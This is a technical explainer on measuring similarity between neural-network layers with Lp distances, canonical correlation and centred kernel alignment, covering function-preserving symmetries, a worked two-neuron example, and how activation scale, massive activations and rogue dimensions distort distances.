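# Comparing neural-network layers with Lp distances, canonical correlation and centred kernel alignment

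## Layer activations and the differences that leave a network's function unchanged

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the activations of the previous layer. Two networks can give the same answers but compute them differently, so researchers compare networks layer by layer to find out whether two training runs learned the same thing, or what further training changed.

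Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, define 53 measures of how similar two networks are, some based on their outputs and some on their internal activations. The simplest method for activations subtracts one layer's values from the other's and combines the differences into a single number, an Lp distance. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling published in 1936, finds weighted sums of neurons in one layer that correlate with weighted sums in the other. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced to the comparison of networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, measures whether the same pairs of inputs have similar activations in both layers. These methods can give very different results for the same two layers, and much of the discrepancy arises because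 they disregard different kinds of difference. Some differences should be disregarded because they don't affect what the network computes. One can reorder, rescale or in some places even rotate a layer's activations, adjust the neighbouring weights to match, and get exactly the same output for every input.

### From a layer to a table of numbers

To compare layers from two networks, a researcher feeds both networks the same inputs in the same order and records the chosen layer's activations in each. For N inputs and a layer of D neurons, the result is an N × D activation matrix. Each row holds the layer's response to one input, and each column holds one neuron's activations across all the inputs. The rows of the two matrices correspond because both networks received the same inputs, but nothing in the procedure makes the columns correspond.

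The scores depend on which inputs are chosen. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues recommend diverse inputs for results that generalise, though these require more computation. Many measures also require centring first, by subtracting each column's average so that every neuron has mean zero over the inputs.

For image networks, one must also decide how to arrange the activations into rows and columns. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position, so for each image it produces a stack of grids, one per filter (a "channel"). A layer with 64 channels on an 8-by-8 grid gives 4,096 numbers per image. One option is to flatten these into a single row of 4,096 columns. The other is to give each position of each image its own row, which leaves 64 columns and 64 times as many rows. After flattening, any measure that disregards column order will treat the top-left corner as exchangeable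 with the bottom-right, which the network's weights do not allow. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, wanted to disregard the order of channels but not of positions, so they used one column per channel and summed over images and positions together.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, produce one vector per token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer, so comparing layers requires choosing a vector to represent the whole text. In *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) use the token that feeds the final classifier. For the language models BERT and ALBERT that is a special classification token, and for SmolLM2 it is the last token of the text. They also repeat all the experiments with the average over all tokens. The choice of vector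 can change the conclusion. *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs* (2021) examines two earlier studies of multilingual models. One used the classification token and a variant of CCA and found that sentence representations diverge, while the other used the token average and CKA and found that they converge. When the researchers tested every combination of these choices, the divergence appeared only with the classification token and the CCA variant together.

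Each pair of activation matrices gives one score. A full comparison scores every layer of one network against every layer of the other, so two 12-layer networks give 144 scores, usually drawn as a coloured grid. If both networks do similar work at similar depths, the best scores should lie along the diagonal. *ContraSim* (2023) tests this on two models that differ only in their initial weights, by checking whether each layer of the first scores highest against the layer at the same depth in the second. Godfrey and colleagues print such grids for pairs of ResNet20s, small image networks, averaged over 16 pairs with different random seeds. When computing power is limited, the survey suggests comparing only selected layers, often the last one before the output.

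Entrywise subtraction requires two matrices of the same shape, so in some networks it cannot compare every pair of layers. The ResNet20's layers, for example, have 16, 32 or 64 channels depending on depth. CCA and CKA can compare matrices of different widths.

### Same shape, different coordinates

Two networks with the same architecture have layers of equal size at equal depth, so their activations at the same depth can always be subtracted. The difference is meaningful only if neuron 5 in one network is related to neuron 5 in the other, which depends on how the networks were produced.

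Two models have a *shared start* if they descend from the same weights, whether trained or initial. Neuron 5 then began as the same neuron in both, so we can expect neuron 5 in one model to correspond to neuron 5 in the other. The section on fine-tuned and compressed models covers how well fine-tuning preserves this correspondence. Two models have an *independent start* if they began from different random weights, in which case there is no reason to expect neurons with the same index to correspond.

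Both situations occur in the standard test collections, sometimes within the same collection. The BERT models in *ReSi* come from 25 separate pretraining runs with different random seeds, whereas Klabunde and colleagues made all their ALBERT models by fine-tuning a single pretrained model, and did the same for SmolLM2. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) uses 100 BERT models, one for each combination of 10 pretraining seeds and 10 fine-tuning seeds. Only 450 of the 4,950 possible pairs share a pretraining run, so an average over all pairs would mostly reflect comparisons between independently pretrained models.

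Independently trained networks can have a lot in common. Kornblith and colleagues took two networks with the same architecture but different initial weights and plotted test images along the two directions in which an intermediate layer's activations varied most. The two clouds of points looked alike. Both networks arranged the inputs similarly relative to each other, which is possible even when no individual columns match.

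The output layer is an exception. Its columns stand for named classes, such as "cat" or "truck", and the labels fix their order in every network, so one should subtract the outputs directly. According to the survey, under a measure that ignores column order, two classifiers would count as equivalent even if they assigned 100% confidence to different classes.

### Changes that other weights can undo

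Take a hidden layer with activation matrix H. It receives a table of inputs X, multiplies by weights W₁, adds biases b₁ and applies an activation function φ to each number separately. The next layer reads the result through weights W₂:

H = φ(XW₁ + b₁), and the next layer receives HW₂.

Now reorder the neurons. Let P be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Replace the weights as follows:

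W₁′ = W₁P, b₁′ = b₁P, W₂′ = PᵀW₂.

The new activation matrix is H′ = HP, which has the same columns as H in a different order. The next layer computes HPPᵀW₂, which equals HW₂ because PPᵀ is the identity, so the change doesn't affect any later layer. This holds for any activation function applied to each neuron separately. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orderings.

Godfrey and colleagues give a two-neuron example using the ReLU activation function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For an input (x₁, x₂), the first network has hidden activations ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(2x₂). Its two outputs are three times the first activation and the second activation unchanged. The second network has the same two neurons in reverse order, with the output weights swapped to match. For the input (1, 1), the hidden activations are (1, 2) in the first network and (2,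 1) in the second, but both networks output (3, 2).

ReLU layers allow more than reordering. For any positive number a, ReLU(ax) = a·ReLU(x), so a neuron can run at ten times its former strength as long as the next layer divides by ten. With S a diagonal matrix that holds one positive factor per neuron, the compensating weights are

W₁′ = W₁S, b₁′ = b₁S, W₂′ = S⁻¹W₂,

and the activation matrix becomes HS. This depends on the straight-line shape of ReLU. Godfrey and colleagues worked out which linear changes pass through seven activation functions: permutations with positive rescaling for ReLU and leaky ReLU, permutations alone for the sigmoid and for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers. Some transformers get the rescaling back by another route. Their feed-forward layers multiply two branches together, and only one branch goes through the activation function. Li and Shen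 (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, note that one can rescale each neuron of the other branch freely and cancel the factors in the matrix that follows.

Rotating values before a ReLU is not generally equivalent to applying some matrix after it. Suppose the two values arriving at a layer are (−3, −1). ReLU turns both into zero, and any matrix applied afterwards still gives zeros. If the two values are first rotated by 45 degrees, they become about (−2.83, 1.41), and ReLU turns them into (0, 1.41). Godfrey and colleagues compared rotation with permutation and positive rescaling on a five-layer image network with a baseline accuracy of about 87%. They transformed the weights feeding one layer, either by a random permutation with random positive rescaling or by a random rotation, then froze the network up to that point and trained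 the remaining layers for another 50 passes through the data. Across ten repetitions, the later layers recovered far better from the permutation and rescaling than from the rotation.

It would be wrong to conclude that rotations never matter, because most of a transformer's traffic does not sit behind an activation function. A transformer keeps a running total, the *residual stream*, to which each block adds its result:

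X_next = X + F(Norm(X)).

Here F is an attention or feed-forward block, and Norm is a normalisation layer applied to the stream before it enters the block. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides each row by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor called the gain. Older models often use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the row's mean.

The entire residual stream is scaled by a positive number g if the embedding matrix, which writes the first vectors into the stream, and every output matrix and output bias that later adds to it are multiplied by g. The weights that read from the stream don't need to change, because the normalisation divides g out again, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid division by zero. The factor generally has to be the same for all coordinates, whereas each neuron in a ReLU layer can have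 its own. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which introduced RMSNorm, shows that its output stays the same when the whole input or the whole weight matrix is rescaled, but not when only individual weight vectors are.

Rotating the stream takes more work. The gains stand in the way, since a rotation mixes coordinates that have different gains. One can move them out of the normalisation and into the weights that follow: multiplying coordinate by coordinate and then by a matrix W is the same as multiplying once by diag(γ)W, where γ is the list of gains. What remains of RMSNorm only divides each row by a multiple of its length. A rotation leaves lengths alone, so for an orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation or reflection, with QQᵀ equal to the identity)

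RMSNorm(XQ) = RMSNorm(X)Q.

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, list every weight that then has to change:

- the embedding matrix becomes W_embd Q;
- each matrix that reads from the stream becomes QᵀW_in;
- each matrix that writes to it becomes W_out Q, and its bias rotates the same way;
- the final matrix that produces the predictions becomes QᵀW_head.

The biases on the reading side and at the head do not change. Each block receives the stream as XQ, and normalisation turns this into RMSNorm(X)Q. The factor Qᵀ in the reading weights then cancels Q before any activation function is applied. The block therefore performs the same computation as before and rotates its output. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) states that the rotation never has to pass through the nonlinearity, so the obstacle in ReLU layers does not arise.

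A model with LayerNorm needs one more change before its stream can be rotated. Subtracting the mean singles out the direction in activation space in which all coordinates are equal, and an arbitrary rotation would move that direction. Ashkboos and colleagues fold the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, which turns the model into an equivalent RMSNorm model that can be rotated. They do this to compress language models, rotating the stream onto its main directions of variation and removing the minor ones. Removing directions loses some accuracy, but the rotation itself does not.

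The changes to activations that preserve a network's function therefore depend on where in the network one records them. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, align independently trained transformers with one orthogonal matrix for the whole residual stream and a separate permutation for each feed-forward layer. Attention heads allow a wider range of changes. A head uses its query and key vectors only through their products, so any invertible matrix applied to the queries can be cancelled in the keys (*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, 2025). Li and Shen caution that some position encodings restrict which matrices can be used.

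All these equivalences concern what a finished network computes, and they may not survive further training. For some pairs of matrices, multiplying the first by c and dividing the second by c leaves the function unchanged. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) finds that the rescaled versions follow different paths once training resumes. The widely used optimiser Adam cancels constant factors in the gradients, so both versions receive the same numerical update, which is a relatively small change to an enlarged matrix and a relatively large one to a shrunken matrix.

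### Invariance

A measure is *invariant* to a change if making that change to either layer never alters the score. A measure that is invariant to rotations therefore gives every rotated copy of a layer the same score, even when the rotation matters.

Permutations are a special case of orthogonal transformations, which are a special case of invertible linear transformations. An invertible linear transformation multiplies the activation matrix by a matrix that has an inverse. Orthogonal transformations, including permutations, preserve the distances and angles between inputs. Invertible linear transformations in general preserve neither, because they can stretch one direction and shrink another. Isotropic scaling multiplies the whole layer's activations by one positive factor, so it preserves angles and multiplies all distances by that factor. Isotropic scaling and per-neuron rescaling are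 both invertible linear transformations, but neither is orthogonal unless every factor is 1.

A measure that is invariant to both orthogonal transformations and per-neuron rescaling is invariant to every invertible linear transformation, as Kornblith and colleagues observe. This is because every invertible matrix is the product of an orthogonal matrix, a positive rescaling of each coordinate and a second orthogonal matrix (its singular value decomposition).

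Researchers disagree about which of these transformations a similarity measure should ignore. The argument for ignoring every invertible linear transformation is that the next layer's weights could undo it. If H is replaced by HM and W₂ by M⁻¹W₂, for any invertible matrix M, the product HW₂ is unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues reply that gradient descent behaves differently on the two versions, and that the relative size of different directions is informative because it recurs across independently trained networks. They choose invariance only to orthogonal transformations and isotropic scaling.

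Ignoring rotations is a sensible default when comparing layers, but it suits some layers better than others. For a residual stream under RMSNorm, rotations are almost exactly the changes that leave the network's function unchanged. For a ReLU layer, this default ignores rotations that do change the function, and it counts per-neuron rescaling as a difference even though the function can stay the same. If the axes already have a fixed meaning, as in a word embedding with a coordinate that runs from "dark" to "bright", then even rotations should count as differences, as Klabunde and colleagues note in their survey.

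### A small worked example

One example with two neurons and four inputs serves for all the measures. Start from three patterns over the inputs:

h1 = (1, 1, −1, −1), h2 = (1, −1, 1, −1), h3 = (1, −1, −1, 1).

Suppose the inputs are photographs of a cat by day, a cat at night, a dog by day and a dog at night. Then h1 distinguishes cats from dogs, h2 distinguishes day from night, and h3 groups the cat by day with the dog at night. Each pattern averages to zero, so centring leaves it unchanged, and no two of the patterns are correlated.

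In the reference layer A, neuron 3h1 carries a strong signal for the animal and neuron h2 carries a weaker one for the light. Each cell below gives both neurons' activations for one input, rounded to two decimals.

| Layer | Neurons | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Change from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3h1, h2 | 3, 1 | 3, −1 | −3, 1 | −3, −1 | (reference) |
| Shuffled copy | h2, 3h1 | 1, 3 | −1, 3 | 1, −3 | −1, −3 | permutation |
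| Doubled copy | 6h1, 2h2 | 6, 2 | 6, −2 | −6, 2 | −6, −2 | isotropic scaling |
| Rotated copy | (3h1+h2)/√2, (−3h1+h2)/√2 | 2.83, −1.41 | 1.41, −2.83 | −1.41, 2.83 | −2.83, 1.41 | orthogonal (45 degrees) |
| Rescaled copy | 3h1, 9h2 | 3, 9 | 3, −9 | −3, 9 | −3, −9 | per-neuron rescaling |
| Changed layer | 3h1, h3 | 3, 1 | 3, −1 | −3, −1 | −3, 1 | no linear map |

The four copies hold the same linearly readable information as A, meaning that any weighted sum of A's neurons can also be written as a weighted sum of each copy's neurons, with other weights. For example, the day-or-night pattern h2 is the second neuron in A, the first neuron in the shuffled copy, half the second neuron in the doubled copy, and a ninth of the second neuron in the rescaled copy. In the rotated copy, it is the sum of the two neurons divided by √2. In the rescaled copy, however, the light is three times as strong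 as the animal, whereas in A it is a third as strong.

The changed layer has lost h2 in this sense. Both its neurons are uncorrelated with h2, so every weighted sum of them is also uncorrelated with whether it is day or night. Yet this looks like the mildest of the five changes, because it only swaps A's rows for inputs 3 and 4 and leaves the first neuron as it was. The layer has lost h2 only linearly. Multiplying h1 by h3 entry by entry gives h2, so a later layer that can multiply could still recover h2 from the changed layer.

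## What an Lp distance computes, and how scale distorts it

Write a_ij for the activation of neuron j on input i in the first model, and b_ij for the same entry in the second. The Lp distance between the two activation matrices is

d_p(A, B) = (Σ |a_ij − b_ij|^p)^(1/p),

where the sum runs over all N × D entries, for N inputs and D neurons. Researchers mostly use p = 1, p = 2 and the limit as p goes to infinity:

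- L1 = Σ |a_ij − b_ij|. Each unit of difference counts equally, wherever it occurs.
- L2 = √(Σ (a_ij − b_ij)²), the Frobenius norm of A − B. One entry that differs by 10 counts as much as 100 entries that differ by 1.
- L∞ = max |a_ij − b_ij|. Only the largest difference counts.

### The number of entries and the choice of axes

L1 and L2 grow with the number of inputs and neurons. Suppose 1,000 inputs pass through a layer of 4,096 neurons, and every activation differs by 0.01 between the two models. L1 is then 40,960, L2 is about 20.2 and L∞ is 0.01. With four times as many inputs, or a layer four times as wide, L1 quadruples, L2 doubles and L∞ stays at 0.01. Dividing L1 by ND gives the mean absolute difference, and dividing L2 by √(ND) gives the root-mean-square (RMS) difference. Both are 0.01 in this example, regardless of the number of inputs or neurons. L∞ needs no such correction, although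 on real activations it tends to rise with the number of inputs, because a larger sample is more likely to include an extreme difference.

An average can hide a change that affects only a few inputs. If ten of the 1,000 inputs instead differ by 1 in every neuron and the other 990 do not differ, the mean absolute difference is still 0.01, but the RMS difference is 0.1 and L∞ is 1. Reporting distances for more than one value of p is therefore worthwhile, because when the RMS difference is much larger than the mean absolute difference, a small part of the matrix accounts for most of the discrepancy.

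Rotating both layers by the same orthogonal matrix Q leaves the L2 distance unchanged, because the difference becomes AQ − BQ = (A − B)Q and Q preserves the length of every row. The L1 and L∞ distances can change because they depend on the axes. For example, if two layers of two neurons differ by (1, 0) on a single input, a 45-degree rotation turns this difference into (0.71, 0.71). L1 then rises from 1 to 1.41 and L∞ falls from 1 to 0.71, while L2 remains 1. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, a rotation can change L1 or L∞ by a factor of up to 64. Rotating only one of the two layers generally changes the L2 distance too.

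The choice of axes matters in real transformers. In a 2023 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers measured the kurtosis of residual-stream vectors, a statistic that is 3 for a bell curve and higher when a few values are extreme. Along the model's own axes the distribution was far from a bell curve, but after a random rotation the kurtosis was almost exactly 3. Such a rotation can leave the model's function unchanged if the weights are adjusted to match, but it spreads the extreme values over many coordinates. L1 and L∞ distances between two models would therefore depend on which equivalent version of each model was compared.

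### Size and agreement in a single number

For a single pair of entries, (a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab. Summing over the whole matrix gives

‖A − B‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2⟨A, B⟩,

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm and ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The first two terms depend only on how large the activations are. The third depends on whether the two layers' activations rise and fall together, but also on their size.

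When two centred layers are unrelated, the products of matching entries are positive about as often as negative, and ⟨A, B⟩ is close to zero. If the layers also have equal norms, the distance between them is close to √2‖A‖, or 1.41‖A‖. The maximum distance for equal norms is 2‖A‖, when B = −A, so unrelated layers can look only moderately different.

Without centring, the distance between unrelated layers is different, because activations after a ReLU are never negative and their products cannot cancel. If every activation is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, the distance between two unrelated layers is about 1.0 times the norm of either layer.

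Shrinking a layer's activations can also lower the distance without making the layers more similar. Two unrelated centred layers that both have norm 10 are about 14.1 apart. If one shrinks to norm 1, the distance falls to about 10.05, although the layers are still unrelated. Replacing that layer with zeros would reduce the distance to exactly 10.

To see how much of a distance comes from size, one can rearrange the identity:

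‖A − B‖² = (‖A‖ − ‖B‖)² + 2‖A‖‖B‖(1 − c), with c = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖‖B‖).

Here c is the cosine similarity of the two matrices, each treated as one long vector. The first term is zero when the norms are equal, and the second is zero when one matrix is a positive multiple of the other.

### The worked example

Recall that reference layer A has one neuron with a strong cat-or-dog signal, 3h1, and one with a weaker day-or-night signal, h2. The changed layer replaces h2 with h3, an unrelated pattern. Its second neuron differs from A's only on inputs 3 and 4, by 2 each time. Therefore L1 is 2 + 2 = 4, L2 is √(4 + 4) = 2.83 and L∞ is 2. The same subtraction for the other layers gives these distances from A:

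| Layer | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Share of squared L2 from unequal norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed layer | 4 | 2.83 | 2 | 0% |
| Rotated copy | 12 | 4.84 | 2.41 | 0% |
| Doubled copy | 16 | 6.32 | 3 | 100% |
| Shuffled copy | 24 | 8.94 | 4 | 0% |
| Rescaled copy | 32 | 16 | 8 | 63% |

The changed layer is the closest to A for every p from 1 upwards, even though it is the only one of the five that has lost any of A's linearly readable information.

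This happens because an Lp distance weights each signal by its amplitude. The day-or-night neuron contributes 4 of the 40 units in A's squared norm, so replacing it entirely adds little to the distance. Multiplying it by nine adds far more, even though another set of weights could undo the change. A layer of zeros, which carries no information about the photographs, would be at an L2 distance of 6.32 from A, the same as the doubled copy.

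Subtracting the shuffled copy B from A pairs h1 with h2. These are uncorrelated, so ⟨A, B⟩ is zero and the distance of 8.94 is √2 times A's norm of 6.32. L2 distance alone cannot distinguish this copy from an unrelated layer of the same norm.

### What a small distance guarantees

A small distance does guarantee something when both sets of activations feed the same later layers. This is the situation when someone compresses or edits the first half of a model and leaves the second half alone. Call the later layers f. They have Lipschitz constant K if, for any two activation vectors x and y,

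‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K‖x − y‖.

In other words, f can increase a difference by a factor of at most K. Applying this to each input, squaring and summing gives

‖f(A) − f(B)‖ ≤ K‖A − B‖.

The outputs therefore differ in L2 by at most K times the L2 distance between the activations. A small L1 distance also keeps the outputs close, since L2 never exceeds L1. A small enough L∞ distance does too, since L2 never exceeds √(ND) times L∞. In transformers, attention mixes information between tokens, so the argument has to treat all the tokens of a text together as one input.

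The usefulness of the guarantee depends on K. For a linear layer, K is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. For ReLU, K is 1. The constants multiply along a chain of layers, so ten layers that can each double a difference can together increase it by a factor of up to 1,024. Actual differences rarely point in the direction that every layer stretches most, so the bound tends to overestimate the increase.

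Equal L2 distances in the residual stream can have very unequal effects on the next block, because the effect of normalisation depends on the vector's length. A difference of 1 at right angles to a stream vector of length 2 turns the vector by about 27 degrees. If the vector has length 200, the same difference turns it by 0.3 degrees.

A small distance between two networks' activations at one layer does not guarantee similar outputs if their later layers differ. The activations can be identical and the outputs opposite if one network's output weights are the negatives of the other's. Klabunde and colleagues point out that two models with different outputs must have dissimilar representations at some layer, unless the final classification layer alone explains the difference, but the dissimilar layer may not be the one a researcher compares. Easy inputs can also make two models look alike,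 while inputs unlike the training data tend to reveal their differences.

Two networks can compute the same function even when the distance between their activations is large. The shuffled copy is far from A, but it gives the same outputs once its output weights are reordered to match. Even when the later layers are identical, activations can differ greatly in a direction that doesn't affect those layers' outputs.

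### Activation norms grow with depth

Since every block of a transformer adds its result to the residual stream, the stream's norm usually increases from layer to layer. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured an increase by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analysed. The average growth per layer was about 11%, 8% and 33%. If two versions of a model differ by 10% of the stream's norm at every layer, and the norm quadruples with depth, the raw L2 distance quadruples too. The versions would then appear to diverge in the later layers on a plot of distance against depth.

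The differences between model families are larger. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) recorded the stream at five layers of GPT-J and Pythia, two open models from the research group EleutherAI, and of Meta's Llama. Across those layers, the mean norm grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama. At each layer, the mean norm was between 4.8 and 20.1 times as large in GPT-J and Pythia as in Llama.

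When the norms differ this much, the L2 distance depends very little on how well the layers agree. The distance must lie between the difference and the sum of the two norms. If one layer's norm is 20.1 times the other's, the distance ranges from 19.1 times the smaller norm, when the layers point in the same direction, to 21.1 times, when they point in opposite directions.

Growth also affects comparisons between neighbouring layers of a single model, where the L2 distance is the norm of what the layer added to the stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) divides this distance by the norm of the stream in Llama 3.1 70B. The ratio drops sharply near the middle of the network and stays low until the last few layers. Raw distances alone would not show this, because a contribution of constant size is a shrinking fraction of a growing stream.

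It is debatable whether one should remove the growth before comparing layers. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) observes that when each block normalises its input, its computation depends far more on the direction of the stream than on its length. On that view, length is mostly a nuisance in a comparison. *LayerRoPE* (2026) argues that the growth is useful because, together with the learned gains of the normalisation layers, it forms a code for depth that helps to control how strongly each block reads from and writes to the stream. Both can be right, since length may matter little for what the next block computes but still determine how much a later addition of a given size can change the stream's direction.

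### A few very large activations

In many language models, a few activations are thousands of times larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an activation as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In one hidden state of LLaMA2-7B, with about 40,000 entries, the four largest were roughly 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2. They occurred in two fixed coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

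The choice of p determines how much these entries matter. Judging from the ranked values the researchers published, the four largest entries make up more than 95% of that state's sum of squares but less than half of its sum of absolute values. The L∞ norm is the largest entry's absolute value.

Two models with the same starting point may both have massive activations in the same places. Most of their size then cancels in the subtraction, but the remainder can still be large. If fine-tuning shifts the largest entry by 1%, or about 26, that adds roughly 690 to the squared L2 distance. Shifting all the other 40,000 entries by 0.1, half the median, adds only 400 in total.

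Sun, Chen and colleagues tested what the massive activations do by overwriting them at the layer where they first appear and running the rest of the model as usual. In LLaMA2-7B, setting them to zero reduced mean accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%, and the model's text predictions collapsed. Setting them to their average over 100 texts left accuracy at 68.94%. The model's performance therefore depends on the average values of these activations but hardly on how they vary between texts, so they act much like a bias term.

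This experiment shows that L2 distance can be a very poor measure of how much a change affects the model, even when the later layers are identical. Across the 100 texts, the largest activation had a standard deviation of 141, so replacing it with its average typically adds about 20,000 to the squared distance. That is fifty times as much as shifting every other entry by half the median adds, yet the replacement had almost no effect on the model.

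Massive activations also distort comparisons between depths. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced them through Llama and Qwen models and found that one or two early blocks add them to the residual stream, and one or a few late blocks cancel them. The paper counts attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so each layer has two. In Llama 2 7B, the activations appear at block 4 of 64 and disappear at block 62. The blocks in between typically contribute 100 to 1,000 times less to the same coordinates. A grid of L2 distances between layers would therefore have a large, nearly uniform region in the middle, mostly because the same few numbers persist there. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B, where the first token's magnitude jumps at one layer and residual connections preserve it afterwards.

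Massive activations are not always necessary for good performance. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed them by changing how a language model normalises its activations, without making the model worse. Two equally capable models could therefore be very far apart in L2 just because only one has massive activations. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds them in image networks too. They emerge in the early layers of vision transformers and build up gradually in ResNet18, a convolutional network.

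Some coordinates are large at many tokens rather than a few. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, call coordinates "rogue dimensions" if their averages are far from zero and they vary much more than the others. They studied BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, language models with 768 coordinates per layer. To test whether distances between tokens reflected the whole vector, they removed the most variable coordinates and checked how well the new Euclidean distances predicted the old ones.

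In XLNet's last layer, removing one coordinate left distances between tokens that explained only about 3% of the variation in the original distances. In GPT-2's ninth layer, the distances still explained 99% after one coordinate was removed, but only 0.2% after three were. These distances are between tokens within one model, but distances between two models are also computed from squared differences, so a coordinate that dominates the first kind can easily dominate the second.

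The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that mattered most to the models' predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dominant coordinates had a negligible effect. Sun, Chen and colleagues, in contrast, observed a collapse because they intervened near the start of the network, where later attention layers still depended on the large values. By the final layer, little computation remains for those values to influence. The size of an activation is therefore not enough to tell whether it matters, since the same large activation can be essential at one depth and irrelevant at another.

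### Constant offsets

A neuron can also have a large activation that hardly varies between inputs. Let Ā and B̄ be the two layers' lists of column averages, and A_c and B_c the centred matrices. Then

‖A − B‖² = ‖A_c − B_c‖² + N‖Ā − B̄‖².

The cross term is zero because every centred column sums to zero. The second term depends only on each neuron's average activation, and it can be much larger than the first.

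Timkey and van Schijndel report that one coordinate in XLNet's final layer averages 180, while the others average close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. Suppose a second, unrelated model has similar activations but no such offset. The offset would add 180² = 32,400 per token to the squared distance, and the other 767 coordinates together would add about 910, so the offset would account for 97% of the total.

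If the next layer applies weights and a bias to the activations, adjusting the bias can cancel the effect of adding a constant to a neuron. In a residual stream with RMSNorm, the bias can only partly cancel it, because the constant also lengthens the vector, and normalisation then shrinks everything else.

### Repairs, and what each one discards

The usual remedy is to transform both matrices before subtracting them. Centring has no effect in the worked example. The table below shows the comparisons with A under three other remedies. The first two columns of numbers are L2 distances, with the second given relative to the norm of the standardised matrix. The last column is a similarity, where 1 is a perfect match.

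| Layer | Divided by Frobenius norm | Each neuron standardised | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled copy | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rescaled copy | 0.89 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Changed layer | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Rotated copy | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Shuffled copy | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |

**Centring** removes the offset term above. It also discards the neurons' baseline levels, so a neuron with a constant high activation in one model and a constant zero in the other becomes a column of zeros in both. Centring fully removes only offsets that are constant across rows. Suppose each row is a token, every text has ten tokens, and a neuron spikes to 2,622 at the first token and is zero elsewhere. The column average is 262, so after centring the first token still has 2,360 and the other nine have −262. Leaving out the first token or comparing only tokens at the same position avoids this.

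**Dividing by the Frobenius norm** gives both matrices a norm of 1. The identity then reduces to

‖A − B‖² = 2 − 2c,

so the distance depends only on the cosine similarity c of the two matrices. It ranges from 0 to 2, with unrelated centred layers near 1.41. The doubled copy falls to 0, as it should if overall scale doesn't matter. What the repair discards is the overall size of the activations, including any growth with depth that may itself be of interest.

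Dividing the whole matrix by a single factor does not stop one neuron from dominating it. The changed layer is still closer to A (0.45) than the rescaled copy is (0.89). In the LLaMA2-7B state above, the norm comes almost entirely from four entries, so dividing by it makes the differences in ordinary activations tiny. The order of centring and dividing also matters, because before centring the norm may consist mostly of offsets.

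Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2023) note in *Deep Networks as Paths on the Manifold of Neural Representations* that one can make a comparison scale-invariant either by first rescaling the matrices to a standard size or by using a distance that ignores size. For one of their measures, they subtract column means, reduce each layer to its 100 main directions of variation, and scale the result to unit Frobenius norm.

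Researchers sometimes divide the distance by the norm of only one layer, to express the change as a fraction of a reference. This is easy to interpret when one model is clearly the original. But the result depends on which layer is the reference. The distance between A and its doubled copy is 100% of A's norm but 50% of the copy's norm.

**Cosine similarity** usually compares the two activation vectors for each input and then averages over inputs, which amounts to scaling every row to length 1. In the example, all rows within a layer have the same length, so the average equals the cosine of the whole matrices. The two values generally differ, because scaling each row separately also discards differences in length between rows.

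Discarding vector lengths may lose little information about ordinary tokens in a language model. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) examined seven Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models and found that vector lengths within a layer vary little, so most of the variation is in direction. Scaling the rows also keeps a first token with massive activations from dominating the total, because it then counts as one row among many.

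A rogue dimension that is large in every row can still dominate cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel found that one coordinate contributed at least 99% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens in XLNet's tenth and eleventh layers. The average in the eleventh layer was 0.98, so nearly all tokens looked almost identical.

Averaged cosines also violate the triangle inequality, the rule that going from X to Z via Y is never shorter than going directly. Clustering or mapping layers requires this property, and Lange and colleagues warn that clustering can go wrong without it. If X and Z are 90 degrees apart and Y is halfway between them, 1 minus the cosine is 0.29 for each step but 1 for the direct route. Using the angle, or the L2 distance after dividing each matrix by its Frobenius norm, avoids the problem.

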